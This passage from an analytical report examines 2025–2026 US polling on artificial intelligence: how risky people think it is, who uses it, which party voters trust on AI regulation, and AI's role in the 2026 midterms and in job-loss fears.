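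Fewer people want AI development to stop than think its risks outweigh its benefits. Quinnipiac gave adults four options in September, and 47% said companies should slow down, while 30% said they should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News also reported that month, in the headline of its own poll, that Americans want to slow AI development "but not stop it". If the public was about as wary in September as NBC's voters were in March, roughly half of those who think the risks outweigh the benefits would not choose even a temporary halt. That is plausible, because people can think AI is too risky now and expect slower development to make it safe.

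### Bad for society, but not for me?

In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 57% of adults called AI bad for society, eight points more than the share who called it bad for them personally. Since 50% called it good for them personally, at least 7% must have said it was bad for society but good for them. The gap was eight points among Democrats and nine among independents. Republicans were six points more likely to call AI good for themselves than good for society.

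The two answers can both be right. A student may save hours by having a chatbot write essays, while a whole class that does the same learns less. About as many people called AI good for them as called it bad, but the negative answers were stronger, with 15% saying it was extremely bad for them and only 3% extremely good. Someone who knew those answers could fairly conclude that AI was doing more harm than good overall.

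People also tend to think they are safer than other people. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates'. On average, they thought they were more likely to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones, which can't be true of the group as a whole.

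News coverage offers another explanation. Tyler and Cook's *The Mass Media and Judgments of Risk* (1984) found evidence that media reports affect people's views of the danger to society more than their views of the danger to themselves. In 2023, for example, 63% of Americans told Gallup that crime was an extremely or very serious problem in the country, but only 17% said the same of their own area. Few people see much crime directly, so they judge the national problem largely from the news.

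The gap for AI is much smaller, at eight points instead of 46. It is much larger for work. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned about their own jobs.

Fox's poll suggests that part of the eight-point gap comes from people whom AI hardly affects. Voters were eight points less likely to say AI hurts their own life than to say it hurts people's daily lives, but they were also seven points less likely to say it helps. More of them chose "no difference" for their own life (43%) than for people in general (28%). "Hurts" led "helps" by almost the same margin in both cases, five points for people in general and four for themselves. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, people who notice no effect had to call AI either good or bad for them, and many may have chosen "good" because nothing bad had happened to them yet.

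Quinnipiac's September results don't fit the idea that people exempt themselves from the harm they expect AI to do. Only 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their own day-to-day lives, while 50% called it good for them personally in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll about two weeks later. Quinnipiac asked what AI *will* do, and people who are content with it today may expect that to change. A pollster could check by asking the same people whether AI is good for them now and whether it will be in ten years.

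## Which voters disliked AI, and which used it

Voters under 35 and women under 50 gave AI its worst ratings in NBC's poll, while men over 50 and well-off voters were almost evenly divided. These ratings come from a March 10 NBC News article and aren't in the poll's toplines. The article lists ratings for seven groups but not the number of people in each.

### The seven groups

The toplines give the makeup of the whole sample, so the group sizes can be estimated. For instance, 48% of voters were under 50 and 51% were women, which suggests about 245 women under 50. The margins below use the earlier formula for net scores. Where NBC published only a net score, the margin is calculated as if 72% of the group took a side, as in the full sample.

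| Group | Estimated interviews | Positive–negative | Net score | Margin of error | Margin with a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–34 | 250 | – | −44 | 9 | 11 |
| Women 18–49 | 245 | – | −41 | 9 | 11 |
| Men over 50 | 250 | – | +2 | 11 | 13 |
| Upper-class voters | 190 | – | +2 | 12 | 15 |
| Republicans | 420 | 33%–33% | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Independents | 120 | 26%–48% | −22 | 15 | 18 |
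| Democrats | 420 | 20%–56% | −36 | 8 | 9 |

The party rows are based on the assumption that NBC counted independents who lean toward a party as its members. If NBC didn't, the poll included about 350 independents, with a margin of 9 points, and about 300 voters in each party.

NBC picked out the first four groups because they had the most negative and most positive views. When many groups are compared, the highest and lowest scores are usually partly due to chance, so these groups would probably score a little closer to the average in another poll. The first two groups overlap, since women under 35 belong to both.

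Even so, the age difference is too large to be chance. Since the overall net rating was minus 20, voters aged 35 and over must have averaged about minus 12, which is 32 points better than the younger group. The margin of error on that gap is 11 points, or 13 with the higher design effect.

Young men must have disliked AI too. If they had been evenly divided, young women would have needed a score of about minus 88 to bring the whole group down to minus 44.

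### How many people use AI

NBC News found that 56% of voters had recently used an AI platform. By occupation, the share was 77% among professionals and managers, 74% among other white-collar workers, 50% among blue-collar workers and 30% among retirees. Each group's figure has a margin of error of five to seven points, so the first two groups may not differ. The overall figure implies a share of about 60% among the remaining 11% of the sample, who were mostly students, stay-at-home parents and people looking for work.

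CNBC's earlier reading of 48% dates from December 2025, so an account that places it in late 2024 is a year too early. The apparent eight-point rise therefore took about three months, after a five-point fall from August to December. People's actual use of AI probably didn't change that much.

Other pollsters' figures for AI use depend heavily on what they count. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February whether they ever use chatbots, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked how often people had used or interacted with AI in the past month. The second question could include reading the AI summary at the top of a search page, which 60% of Pew's respondents said they do.

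| Pollster | Date | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | February–March 2026 | An AI platform in the past two or three months | 56% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Ever using chatbots | 49% |
| YouGov | February 2026 | Ever having used AI | 63% |
| YouGov | February 2026 | Using AI regularly | 23% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | Using or interacting with AI in the past month | 83% |
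| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | The same | 79% |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | Using AI at least weekly | 56% |

It isn't clear that AI use grew during 2026. Navigator's figure for weekly use was seven points higher in October than the previous December. But in Annenberg's surveys, which questioned mostly the same people twice, the share who never used AI rose from 16% in winter to 21% in summer, and the share using it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%.

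Chatbot use falls with age. In Pew Research Center's survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and over. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) described the age gap as narrowing. Pew's figures fit that description for adults aged 30 to 49, who have nearly caught up with the youngest adults since 2024, but the gap between the youngest and oldest groups was 43 points in both years.

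The difference in AI use between the sexes is smaller. The University of South Carolina found in 2025 that men used AI more than women but that the gap was closing. Among people aged 14 to 29, Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reported weekly use by 54% of males and 50% of females, a difference that could be due to chance. Black Americans used AI more than average in both that survey and Navigator's September survey.

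### Using AI and disliking it

NBC published ratings by age and use by occupation, so its poll can't show whether the people who use AI are the ones who dislike it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center published data on both use and opinion. It divided adults into non-users, light users (up to "a few times" in the past month) and heavy users ("many times" or "almost every day"), and asked what effect AI will have on the country over ten years.

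| Survey | Non-users, positive–negative | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2026 | 11%–46% | 15%–47% | 23%–34% |
| June–July 2026 | 9%–54% | 14%–40% | 29%–29% |

Heavy users were the least negative both times. Young adults were the most negative of all, even though they are more often heavy users than older people are.

How much should use matter to the age groups? Suppose that people's views depended only on how much they use AI. In the winter survey, 43% of adults under 30 were heavy users, 45% light users and 12% non-users. The net scores for those levels of use were minus 11, minus 32 and minus 35, so the predicted score for the group is

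0.43 × (−11) + 0.45 × (−32) + 0.12 × (−35) = −23

The same calculation for the other ages gives the table below.

| Age | Heavy users | Net score predicted from use | Actual net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 43% | −23 | −44 |
| 30–49 | 46% | −22 | −27 |
| 50–64 | 32% | −26 | −20 |
| 65 and over | 31% | −26 | −11 |

Based on differences in AI use alone, the youngest group should have been about three points less negative about AI than the oldest, but it was 33 points more negative. The summer survey showed much the same pattern. Adults under 30 scored 17 points below the level predicted from their use, and those 65 and over scored 18 points above it. Something else about being young must outweigh any effect of using AI.

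Using AI may not make people view it more favorably, because disliking AI could instead lead them to avoid it. Anyone who gave it up in disgust between the two surveys would have been counted as a user in the first and a non-user in the second. Annenberg could test this by checking whether people's opinions worsened before or after they began using AI less.

Gallup found the same pattern among young people alone, in a survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 taken on almost the same days as NBC's. AI made 18% of daily users angry, compared with 59% of people who never use it, and 44% of daily users excited, compared with 4% of those who never use it. But the share of daily users who were excited had fallen by 18 points in a year, while overall use had hardly changed.

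In Gallup's survey, nearly two-thirds of the young people who were angry about AI used it at least once every few months. Overall, 31% of respondents were angry and 19% never used AI. Since 59% of the non-users were angry, angry non-users made up about 11% of all respondents, or just over a third of the angry group.

In Navigator's October survey, which covers all ages, 35% of people with an unfavorable view of AI reported using it. That figure must refer to frequent use, probably weekly, because at least half of this group must use AI sometimes: 45% of Americans viewed it unfavorably, and only 22% said they never use it. If the figure is weekly, about 16% of Americans dislike AI but use it every week. Weekly use among everyone else would be about 73%, so people who dislike AI would be much less likely to use it weekly, though many still do.

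Mixed views of AI may be one reason. Among Gallup's respondents, 56% agreed that AI helps people finish work faster and 80% thought such tools were likely to make learning harder, so at least 36% believed both. Some also expect to have little choice about using AI. About half of the schoolchildren surveyed thought they would need to know how to use it in college or other classes after high school.

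### Are the young really more hostile?

Most polls, like NBC's, found that younger people are more negative about AI, but some did not. Napolitan News Service (2025) found in December that voters aged 18 to 34 were the most optimistic about AI, and Boudreau reported in September that people under 55 viewed it more favorably than older people did. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found rising concern among the young but slightly more among people 65 and over.

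| Pollster | Date | Subject of the question | Younger group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napolitan News Service | December 2025 | Good or bad for America | 18–34: 57% good | All voters: 41% good |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Effect on society over 20 years | 18–29: net −34 | 65 and over: net −20 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | Effect on the US over ten years | 18–29: net −44 | 65 and over: net −11 |
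| NBC News | February–March 2026 | Feelings | 18–34: net −44 | 35 and over: net −12 (calculated) |
| McClain and Park | June 2026 | Excited or concerned | 18–29: net −44 | 65 and over: net −55 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | Effect on the US over ten years | 18–29: net −36 | 65 and over: net −9 |
| Boudreau | September 2026 | Favorability | Under 55: net +1 | 55 and over: net −20 |
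| ABC News | October 2026 | Good or bad for society | Under 30: 65% bad | 40 and over: 53% bad |

Navigator's split at age 55 doesn't explain the conflict. Grouping 25-year-olds with 50-year-olds could hide hostility among the youngest, but in Annenberg's winter survey each age group was less negative than the next younger one, so a split at 55 would still have shown more hostility on the younger side.

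The wording explains more, because Pew asked its two questions of the same standing panel, four months apart, and got opposite age patterns. Among adults under 30, 48% expected AI to harm society, compared with 35% of those 65 and over. But when asked about AI in daily life, 55% of the youngest group and 59% of the oldest were more concerned than excited. Part of the reason may be that 21% of the oldest group answered "not sure" about society, an option that the concern question in Pew Research Center's topline didn't offer. An older person who doesn't know what AI will do can easily feel more concerned than excited.

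Wording alone can't explain the gap between the NBC and Napolitan results for young voters. Napolitan News Service (2025) named ChatGPT in its question, and young people use ChatGPT far more than older people do, so the example probably made their answers more favorable. But a net score of minus 44 means that at least 44% of NBC's young voters had negative feelings about AI. Even if all the others had called AI good for America, they would have made up only 56%, one point below Napolitan's figure.

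Opinion may have changed between polls. McClain and Park report that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56% to 47%. Young adults were the least worried age group in 2024. The trend makes Napolitan's 2025 result easier to believe, but Navigator's September 2026 result harder to explain.

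The pollsters' recruiting methods are a more plausible explanation. Pew, Annenberg and Ipsos, which conducted the ABC poll, recruit their panels at random, and all three found young people more negative about AI's effect on society or the country. Napolitan polled online, and Navigator probably still relied on online volunteers in September. That month, 75% of Navigator's respondents aged 18 to 34 used AI at least weekly, compared with about half of Gallup's 14- to 29-year-olds.

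However, heavier AI use alone wouldn't explain the difference, so Navigator's volunteers would have to differ from other young people in other ways too. In Annenberg's summer survey, heavy users' net score was 26 points above light users'. If heavy users replaced light users in a quarter of a young sample, its score would rise by only six or seven points.

The polls disagree largely about men. In Navigator's September survey, men under 55 viewed AI favorably by 58% to 37%, while women under 55 viewed it unfavorably by 55% to 36%. Men 55 and over had a net favorability of minus 10, which implies about minus 29 for women of that age. Net favorability was therefore higher in the younger group by about 31 points among men and 10 among women. In NBC's poll, young men are very unlikely to have viewed AI favorably overall.

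The Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) supports NBC, at least on one narrow question. Among men aged 18 to 29, 40% expected AI to take away more opportunities for them than it creates, and 15% expected the reverse. NBC and Navigator could help settle the matter by publishing their ratings for men under 35.

There is good evidence that young adults are the most pessimistic about what AI will do to society. The evidence that they like AI less than older people do is weaker, because NBC and Navigator asked nearly the same question and got opposite answers.

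### Women and men

Women were more negative about AI than men in every survey that published their overall opinions separately. In December 2025, Russell and colleagues reported that 57% of men viewed AI favorably, compared with 41% of women. In the September figures, the net score among women under 55 was 40 points lower than among men under 55. In the Harvard poll, 48% of young women expected to lose opportunities to AI, eight points more than young men.

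NBC's extremes, women under 50 and men over 50, fit this pattern, but they differ in both age and sex. The gap between them is the largest the pollsters could find, and neither age nor sex accounts for all of it. The other half of the sample, younger men and older women, must have averaged about minus 21.

### Republicans and Democrats

The party gap in NBC's poll was 36 points, with a margin of error of 11. Most other polls found a gap in the same direction, usually a smaller one. In September, Trump's 2024 voters viewed AI favorably by 50% to 44%, while Harris's viewed it unfavorably by 59% to 39%, according to Boudreau. In October, ABC News found that 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. Annenberg found a party gap in net score of 15 points in winter and 12 in summer.

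Pew's question about concern is again the exception. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats in the June 2025 survey were more concerned than excited. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats in earlier years. The two sets of results are compatible, because a Republican can worry about AI in daily life and still think the country is better off with it.

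In Annenberg's summer survey, 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were heavy users of AI, so use doesn't explain the party gap. Nor does party explain the age gap in NBC's poll. Voters under 35 scored minus 44, but they would have scored minus 36 if all of them had been Democrats with typical Democratic views.

### Class and education

NBC's upper-class voters were the 19% who described themselves as upper middle class or well-to-do. Their net rating of AI was plus 2, which implies about minus 25 for everyone else. That 27-point gap has a margin of error of 13 points, or 16 if the design effect is 1.5. Micah Roberts of Public Opinion Strategies told NBC News that negativity toward AI also drops as education rises, but the article gave no ratings by education. Roberts linked the low ratings among younger voters and women under 50 to fears about jobs.

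Better-off and better-educated people use AI more. In Navigator's September survey, 67% of people earning over $100,000 used it at least weekly, compared with 55% of all respondents. In an October 2025 Federal Reserve survey reported by The Washington Times (2026), workers with graduate degrees were more than four times as likely to use generative AI on the job as those with only a high school diploma. Users in that survey more often expected AI to help their careers than to replace them.

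Having a degree, however, seems to make little difference to young people's overall outlook on AI. In the Harvard poll, 49% of young college graduates expected AI to take away more opportunities than it creates, compared with 42% of those without a degree. But more graduates also expected gains (18% to 11%), so in both groups pessimists outnumbered optimists by 31 percentage points.

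## Trust in Republicans and Democrats to handle AI

When NBC's pollsters asked which party would do a better job of dealing with AI, 20% of voters chose the Republicans and 19% the Democrats. Another 24% thought the two would do about the same, 33% said neither would do a good job, and 4% weren't sure. The one-point Republican lead has a margin of error of about four points, so the parties were tied. Only 39% of voters chose either party, about half the share on other issues.

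### AI beside seven other issues

NBC News asked the same question about eight issues. Only half the sample answered on constitutional rights, and the other half on democracy.

| Issue | Democrats | Republicans | Chose either party | About the same | Neither good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border security | 26% | 53% | 79% | 8% | 13% |
| Crime | 25% | 47% | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| Immigration | 34% | 46% | 80% | 5% | 14% |
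| AI | 19% | 20% | 39% | 24% | 33% |
| The economy | 40% | 40% | 80% | 7% | 12% |
| Constitutional rights | 46% | 39% | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| Democracy | 47% | 36% | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| Healthcare | 48% | 28% | 76% | 7% | 17% |

The parties also tied on the economy, but 80% of voters picked a party on that issue, while most did not on AI. The toplines include earlier readings for the other seven issues, some going back to 1991, and "neither" did not reach 33% in any of them. The highest was 28%, for the economy in October 1993.

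A third of voters trusted neither party to handle AI, but NBC News wrote that voters "don't trust either political party" on the issue, and The Washington Times reported much the same. NBC also wrote that a plurality didn't believe either party was doing a good job on AI policy, but the question was which party *would* do better. A voter could think that neither had done anything useful yet and still expect more from one of them.

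### Distrust, or not knowing what the parties want

The toplines don't show whether voters answered "neither" because they distrust both parties or because they have no idea what either would do about AI. The pollsters offered "about the same" and "neither" as part of the question, while people apparently had to volunteer that they weren't sure. That made "neither" an easy answer for someone who knew nothing about either party's plans.

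In NBC's poll, 12% of voters said that neither party would do a good job on the economy, and the figure for AI was 21 points higher. A general dislike of politicians can't explain this gap, even though more than half of voters had negative feelings toward each party.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on September 29, gives better evidence. It asked registered voters which party could do a better job on seven issues. On AI, 16% had no opinion, compared with 4% to 6% on the other six. Another 13% volunteered that there was no difference between the parties on AI. That was more than on most issues, but less than the 16% who said so about corruption in government, where only 6% had no opinion. Distrust of both parties probably looks like the corruption result, with many people seeing no difference and few unsure. Some voters seem to have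 distrusted both parties on AI too, but AI stood out for how many had no opinion.

In September, Boudreau reported that only 19% of Americans thought Trump and congressional Republicans were focused on AI, and only 13% thought congressional Democrats were. Rothschild (2026) wrote in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that political positions on AI kept shifting, which made it hard for voters to tell what each party planned to do.

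Some distrust could still be specific to AI. A voter may trust one party with taxes but think nobody in Congress understands the technology. Pollsters could find out how common this is by asking people what each party wants to do about AI before asking which one they trust.

### Later polls with fewer answers

Polls taken in the fall found many more voters willing to choose a party.

| Poll | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone else | Democrats' share of those who chose |
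|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | February–March 2026 | 19% | 20% | 61% | 49% |
| New York Times/Siena (Rothschild) | September 2026 | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | 42% | 29% | 29% | 59% |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |

Much of the increase comes from the answer options each poll offered. Quinnipiac's question named only the two parties, so respondents who saw no difference between them had to volunteer that answer. The share choosing a party was higher than in NBC's March poll by 10 points on the economy, 10 on healthcare and 11 on immigration. On AI it was 32 points higher, at 71% compared with 39%. Some voters will have formed a view during six months of news about AI, but many probably already had a weak preference that they could leave unstated in NBC's poll.

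NBC's own poll shows a similar effect. The pollsters also asked which party would better handle the issues voters considered most important, and this time they didn't offer "neither" as an answer. About 93% chose a party.

AI was the only issue in the New York Times/Siena poll on which Republicans led, and their lead of 42% to 40% was well within the margin of error. Those figures nearly match the shares of voters who identified with or leaned toward each party in NBC's sample (42% each), as they would if nearly everyone had named the party they usually prefer. Party preference may also explain the differences between groups. Republicans trailed on AI by 32 points among voters aged 18 to 29 and led by 15 among those aged 45 to 64. They led by 14 points among men and trailed by six among women.

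Quinnipiac's poll came out two weeks later and had the Democrats 13 points ahead on AI, a 15-point difference from the Times/Siena result. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if each poll reached about 1,000 voters, the margin of error on that difference is about eight points, or nine with a design effect of 1.5. A more Democratic sample doesn't explain the difference either, because on the three other issues both polls asked about, the Democratic lead averaged about seven points in each.

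| Issue | Democratic lead, New York Times/Siena | Democratic lead, Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 7 | 6 |
| Cost of living | 8 | 13 |
| Immigration | 7 | 3 |
| AI | −2 | 13 |

Something therefore affected AI in particular. Trump's attacks on people who warn about AI may have reduced support for Republicans between the two polls. The wording may also have mattered, since the Times and Siena asked whom voters *trust more* and Quinnipiac asked who *can do a better job*. Small changes in wording can shift many answers when people don't hold their opinions firmly.

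Navigator's question compared the Democrats with "Trump and Republicans", and including Trump's name may have put some people off. The Democrats led by nine points, which is more than the lead's margin of error of about five points. But even a month before the election, 44% trusted neither side on AI or weren't sure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy.

### Was the issue "up for grabs"?

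Bill McInturff, a pollster at Public Opinion Strategies, the Republican firm on NBC's team, called the AI issue "up for grabs". That was right in March, when neither party had an advantage and most voters hadn't picked one. In April, Fox News also found voters closely divided on which party would handle AI better.

By late September the Democrats seemed to be ahead on AI, though the Times/Siena poll did not show a Democratic lead. Part of their lead probably came from the general swing against Republicans that year. Between NBC's poll and Quinnipiac's, the balance moved toward the Democrats by 14 points on AI, 15 on immigration, six on the economy and four on healthcare. They gained on almost every issue over those six months, so they could have gained on AI without winning anyone over with an AI policy.

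Democrats agreed that AI was urgent, but they had no common policy to win people over with. Rothschild described them as "all over the map" on the issue.

"Up for grabs" also implies that a party could win voters' trust on AI. NBC's figures on immigration suggest that this can happen, but slowly. In November 2005, 25% of adults thought Democrats would deal with immigration better, 19% thought Republicans would, and 26% said neither would do well. The 44% who chose a party was not much higher than the share who did so on AI in 2026. By March 2026, 80% of registered voters chose a party on immigration. Voters have become more partisan in general, but the share choosing a party on the economy rose less than half as much, from 64% to 80%.

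Whichever party gets ahead on AI could lose its lead quickly, as Democrats did on immigration. They led on that issue by six points in October 2020 and trailed by nine a year later.

People with money at stake in AI policy acted as if neither party had settled its position. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Both groups back Republicans and Democrats, which makes sense if the important divisions over AI are within the parties rather than between them.

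### Approval of Trump's handling of AI

Trump's position changed during the fall. In mid-September, Rothschild described Trump's approach to expanding AI as "all-gas, no-brakes". On September 14, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On September 29, he and several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter described in *What's In A Name?* (2026). At his summit with the companies, he argued that they should "self-regulate", as Navigator Research noted.

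By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Three polls from September and October measured what Americans thought of his record on AI.

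| Poll | Date | Approve or "well" | Disapprove or "poorly" | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Poll | Published September 14 | 23% | 57% | 20% |
| *Trump and AI* | September 15–16 | 19% | 52% | 29% |
| Navigator Research | October 1–5 | 33% | 52% | 15% |

The first of these, UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), also compares its results with March's. The share who thought Trump had handled AI poorly rose from 50% to 57%, more than chance would easily explain. The university published the result on the day of the "hoax" remark, so the remark can't have caused the rise.

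The second, *Trump and AI* (2026), surveyed 1,007 likely voters online. Only 2% were unsure whether they approved of Trump's performance as president, but 29% were unsure about his AI policy. Among Republicans, 77% approved of his overall performance. On his AI policy, 40% of Republicans approved, 42% were unsure, and 18% disapproved. Many Republicans apparently didn't know what the policy was or hadn't decided what they thought of it, so Trump's low approval on AI doesn't mean that his party had turned against him on the issue.

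In the same poll, 76% of likely voters said they put safety first on AI and 12% said innovation, while 55% said Trump puts innovation first and 13% said safety. So at least 31% wanted safety first and thought Trump put innovation first. Even among Republicans, 73% wanted safety first and only 28% thought Trump did, so at least 45% wanted safety first but didn't think he put it first. Yet few of them disapproved of his policy. They may have cared more about other things, or given him the benefit of the doubt.

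There is no good evidence that the accord helped Trump, because none of the three pollsters asked the question both before and after it. Among people who gave an opinion, 39% approved in Navigator's poll, compared with 27% in *Trump and AI*, and the 12-point difference is about twice its margin of error. Navigator's interviews began two days after Trump signed the accord. (Navigator describes the summit as "weeks" earlier, but its report came out on October 20.) But pollsters can easily differ by that much for other reasons, and Navigator's October sample had an unusually favorable view of AI, especially among Republicans.

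### What voters wanted the government to do

Voters had clearer opinions about regulating AI than about how either party would handle it. In NBC's September survey, 81% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll that month, 86% of adults said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Ninety-one percent thought it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it was very important.

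Support that broad has to include most Republicans. If Republicans and those who lean Republican make up 42% of adults, as they did of NBC's voters, at least two-thirds of them must have supported the standards for the total to reach 86%, even if everyone else did too.

The support may be weaker than it looks. "Guardrails" is an appealing word that doesn't refer to a particular law, and people who say the government does too little may disagree about what more it should do. Quinnipiac's question on standards is better because it includes a drawback, slower development. But in the same poll, 77% said companies should slow down or stop anyway, so slower development isn't a drawback for them. A stronger test would ask whether people would still want standards that made AI products more expensive or let China take the lead. Trump has made the argument about China, which Quinnipiac's question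 didn't include.

Even so, the 86% would have to fall by more than 36 points to become a minority. The accord also falls short of what people told Quinnipiac they wanted, because the companies' commitments to the White House are voluntary, and the poll question was about requiring companies to meet independent standards.

Quinnipiac's poll of registered voters also found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. That figure is weak evidence of how people would vote, because candidates also take positions on many other issues. A Republican voter who wants both strict AI rules and low taxes, for example, may have to choose between them.

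### How much AI mattered to voters

NBC's March list of important issues left out AI, but other pollsters included it. Navigator found that 7% named AI as a priority for the president and Congress in December 2025 and 16% in September 2026. That increase is far outside the margin of error, but AI still ranked far below inflation and living costs (60%), jobs and the economy (44%), and healthcare (38%).

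These percentages add up to well over 100, so people could evidently name several priorities. Questions that allow fewer answers give much lower figures. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters picked the biggest issue facing the country and then the second biggest. Only 2% put AI first and another 2% put it second, compared with 29% and 16% for the cost of living. AI's combined 4% is close to the 6% who had put it among their top two issues in Jain's poll a few weeks earlier.

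An issue that ranks low can still matter politically. In Puck's poll, AI tied with taxes and finished ahead of abortion, gun rights and education, and politicians don't ignore any of those. An issue can decide a close race if a small group of voters cares enough about it to switch sides. But those voters would need to see a difference between the candidates, and in March most voters didn't see either party as better on AI.

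Support for regulation was therefore broad, but few people treated it as urgent. A politician who opposed safety standards would have disagreed with most voters, but might not have lost many votes over it.

### AI in the November midterms

Democrats won the House and the Senate from the Republicans on November 3 (Quarshie, 2026, *Shifting demographics helped Democrats win big*). Commentators disagreed about how much AI contributed. The Conversation's *Backlash against data centers helped Democrats win the midterms* (2026) called the elections "a stunning rebuke" to the AI industry. Opponents of data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, won 46 of the 47 local ballot measures that Lundry (2026) tracked in *Data Center Doldrums*. But Lundry concluded that it "wasn't an AI election" and that it was about affordability, with data centers being the part of that problem that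 voters could see.

The exit polls partly support both sides. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, also cited exit polls in which a majority called data centers a top issue.

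Calling an issue one of several major factors is a low bar, because voters can say it about every issue on a list. Hartig (2026) reported in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, about 30 points more than the bare majority who called data centers a major factor.

The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). When voters had to choose just one issue as the most important, about four in ten named the economy and about three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That leaves roughly three in ten for immigration, healthcare, crime, AI and everything else combined.

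It is harder to tell whether AI changed votes than whether voters cared about it. CBS concluded that opposition to data centers benefited Democrats, because most people who opposed having one nearby voted Democratic. But Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers, so the pattern would appear even if the issue hadn't changed any votes. Most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area, and they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. In its main exit poll report, CBS News (2026) emphasized economic frustration. Most voters said inflation had been a hardship, and those who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats.

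The races for governor are suggestive but have the same problem. Democrats ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia after taking a hard line against data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). All three states have a lot of data center development. But Democrats were winning across the country that night, and these candidates also had other policies. A fairer test would check whether they gained more votes since the previous election than Democrats in similar states who said little about data centers.

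The largest Democratic advantage on an AI-related issue comes from a poll whose sponsor has an interest in the result. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. Hart Research, the Democratic firm on NBC's polling team, conducted the poll for the advocacy group Climate Power. The figure covers only battleground voters, but if it is roughly right, Democrats had done better on data centers than on AI itself. Navigator had put them nine points ahead on AI a month earlier, with 44% of voters still uncommitted.

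## Lost jobs as an explanation of the backlash

Micah Roberts of Public Opinion Strategies attributed AI's low ratings largely to fear for jobs. Roberts told NBC News that people worry about AI "negatively impacting jobs" and that this matters most to younger voters and women under 50. Roberts also said that people with more education view AI less negatively, and that "there's clearly a work component that is tied to this". Angelo gave a similar account in Fortune, calling predictions about the job market a "fresh reason" for Americans to criticize AI.

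For lost jobs to explain the backlash, voters must expect AI to eliminate jobs, the groups that dislike AI most must expect this more than other people do or have more to lose from it, and this expectation must be what makes them dislike AI. NBC's published results on AI cover only how voters rate it and who uses it. The closest the pollsters came to testing the explanation was asking half the sample about their own finances. In that half, 38% thought their finances were getting worse and 27% thought they were getting better, compared with 18% and 39% in September 2019. Voters were gloomier about money than before the pandemic, but nothing in the toplines connects that to AI.

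NBC's article supported Roberts's explanation with two studies of the labor market. Such studies can't show why people dislike AI, because people's beliefs about job losses may not match the actual losses. But if AI is making it harder for young people to find work, Roberts's explanation of their hostility becomes more plausible.

### The two studies NBC cited

The better known of the two is a Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up, then compared young workers in the most and least exposed occupations within the same firms. Comparing within firms removes the effect of anything that hits a whole firm equally, such as a general hiring freeze. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022,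 employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the least exposed ones.

NBC wrote that these workers were in exposed industries, but the study grouped people by occupation, so a young programmer at a hospital counts as exposed. The reported decline is also relative. The actual number of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by only 6%, while the number of older workers in them rose by 6% to 9%.

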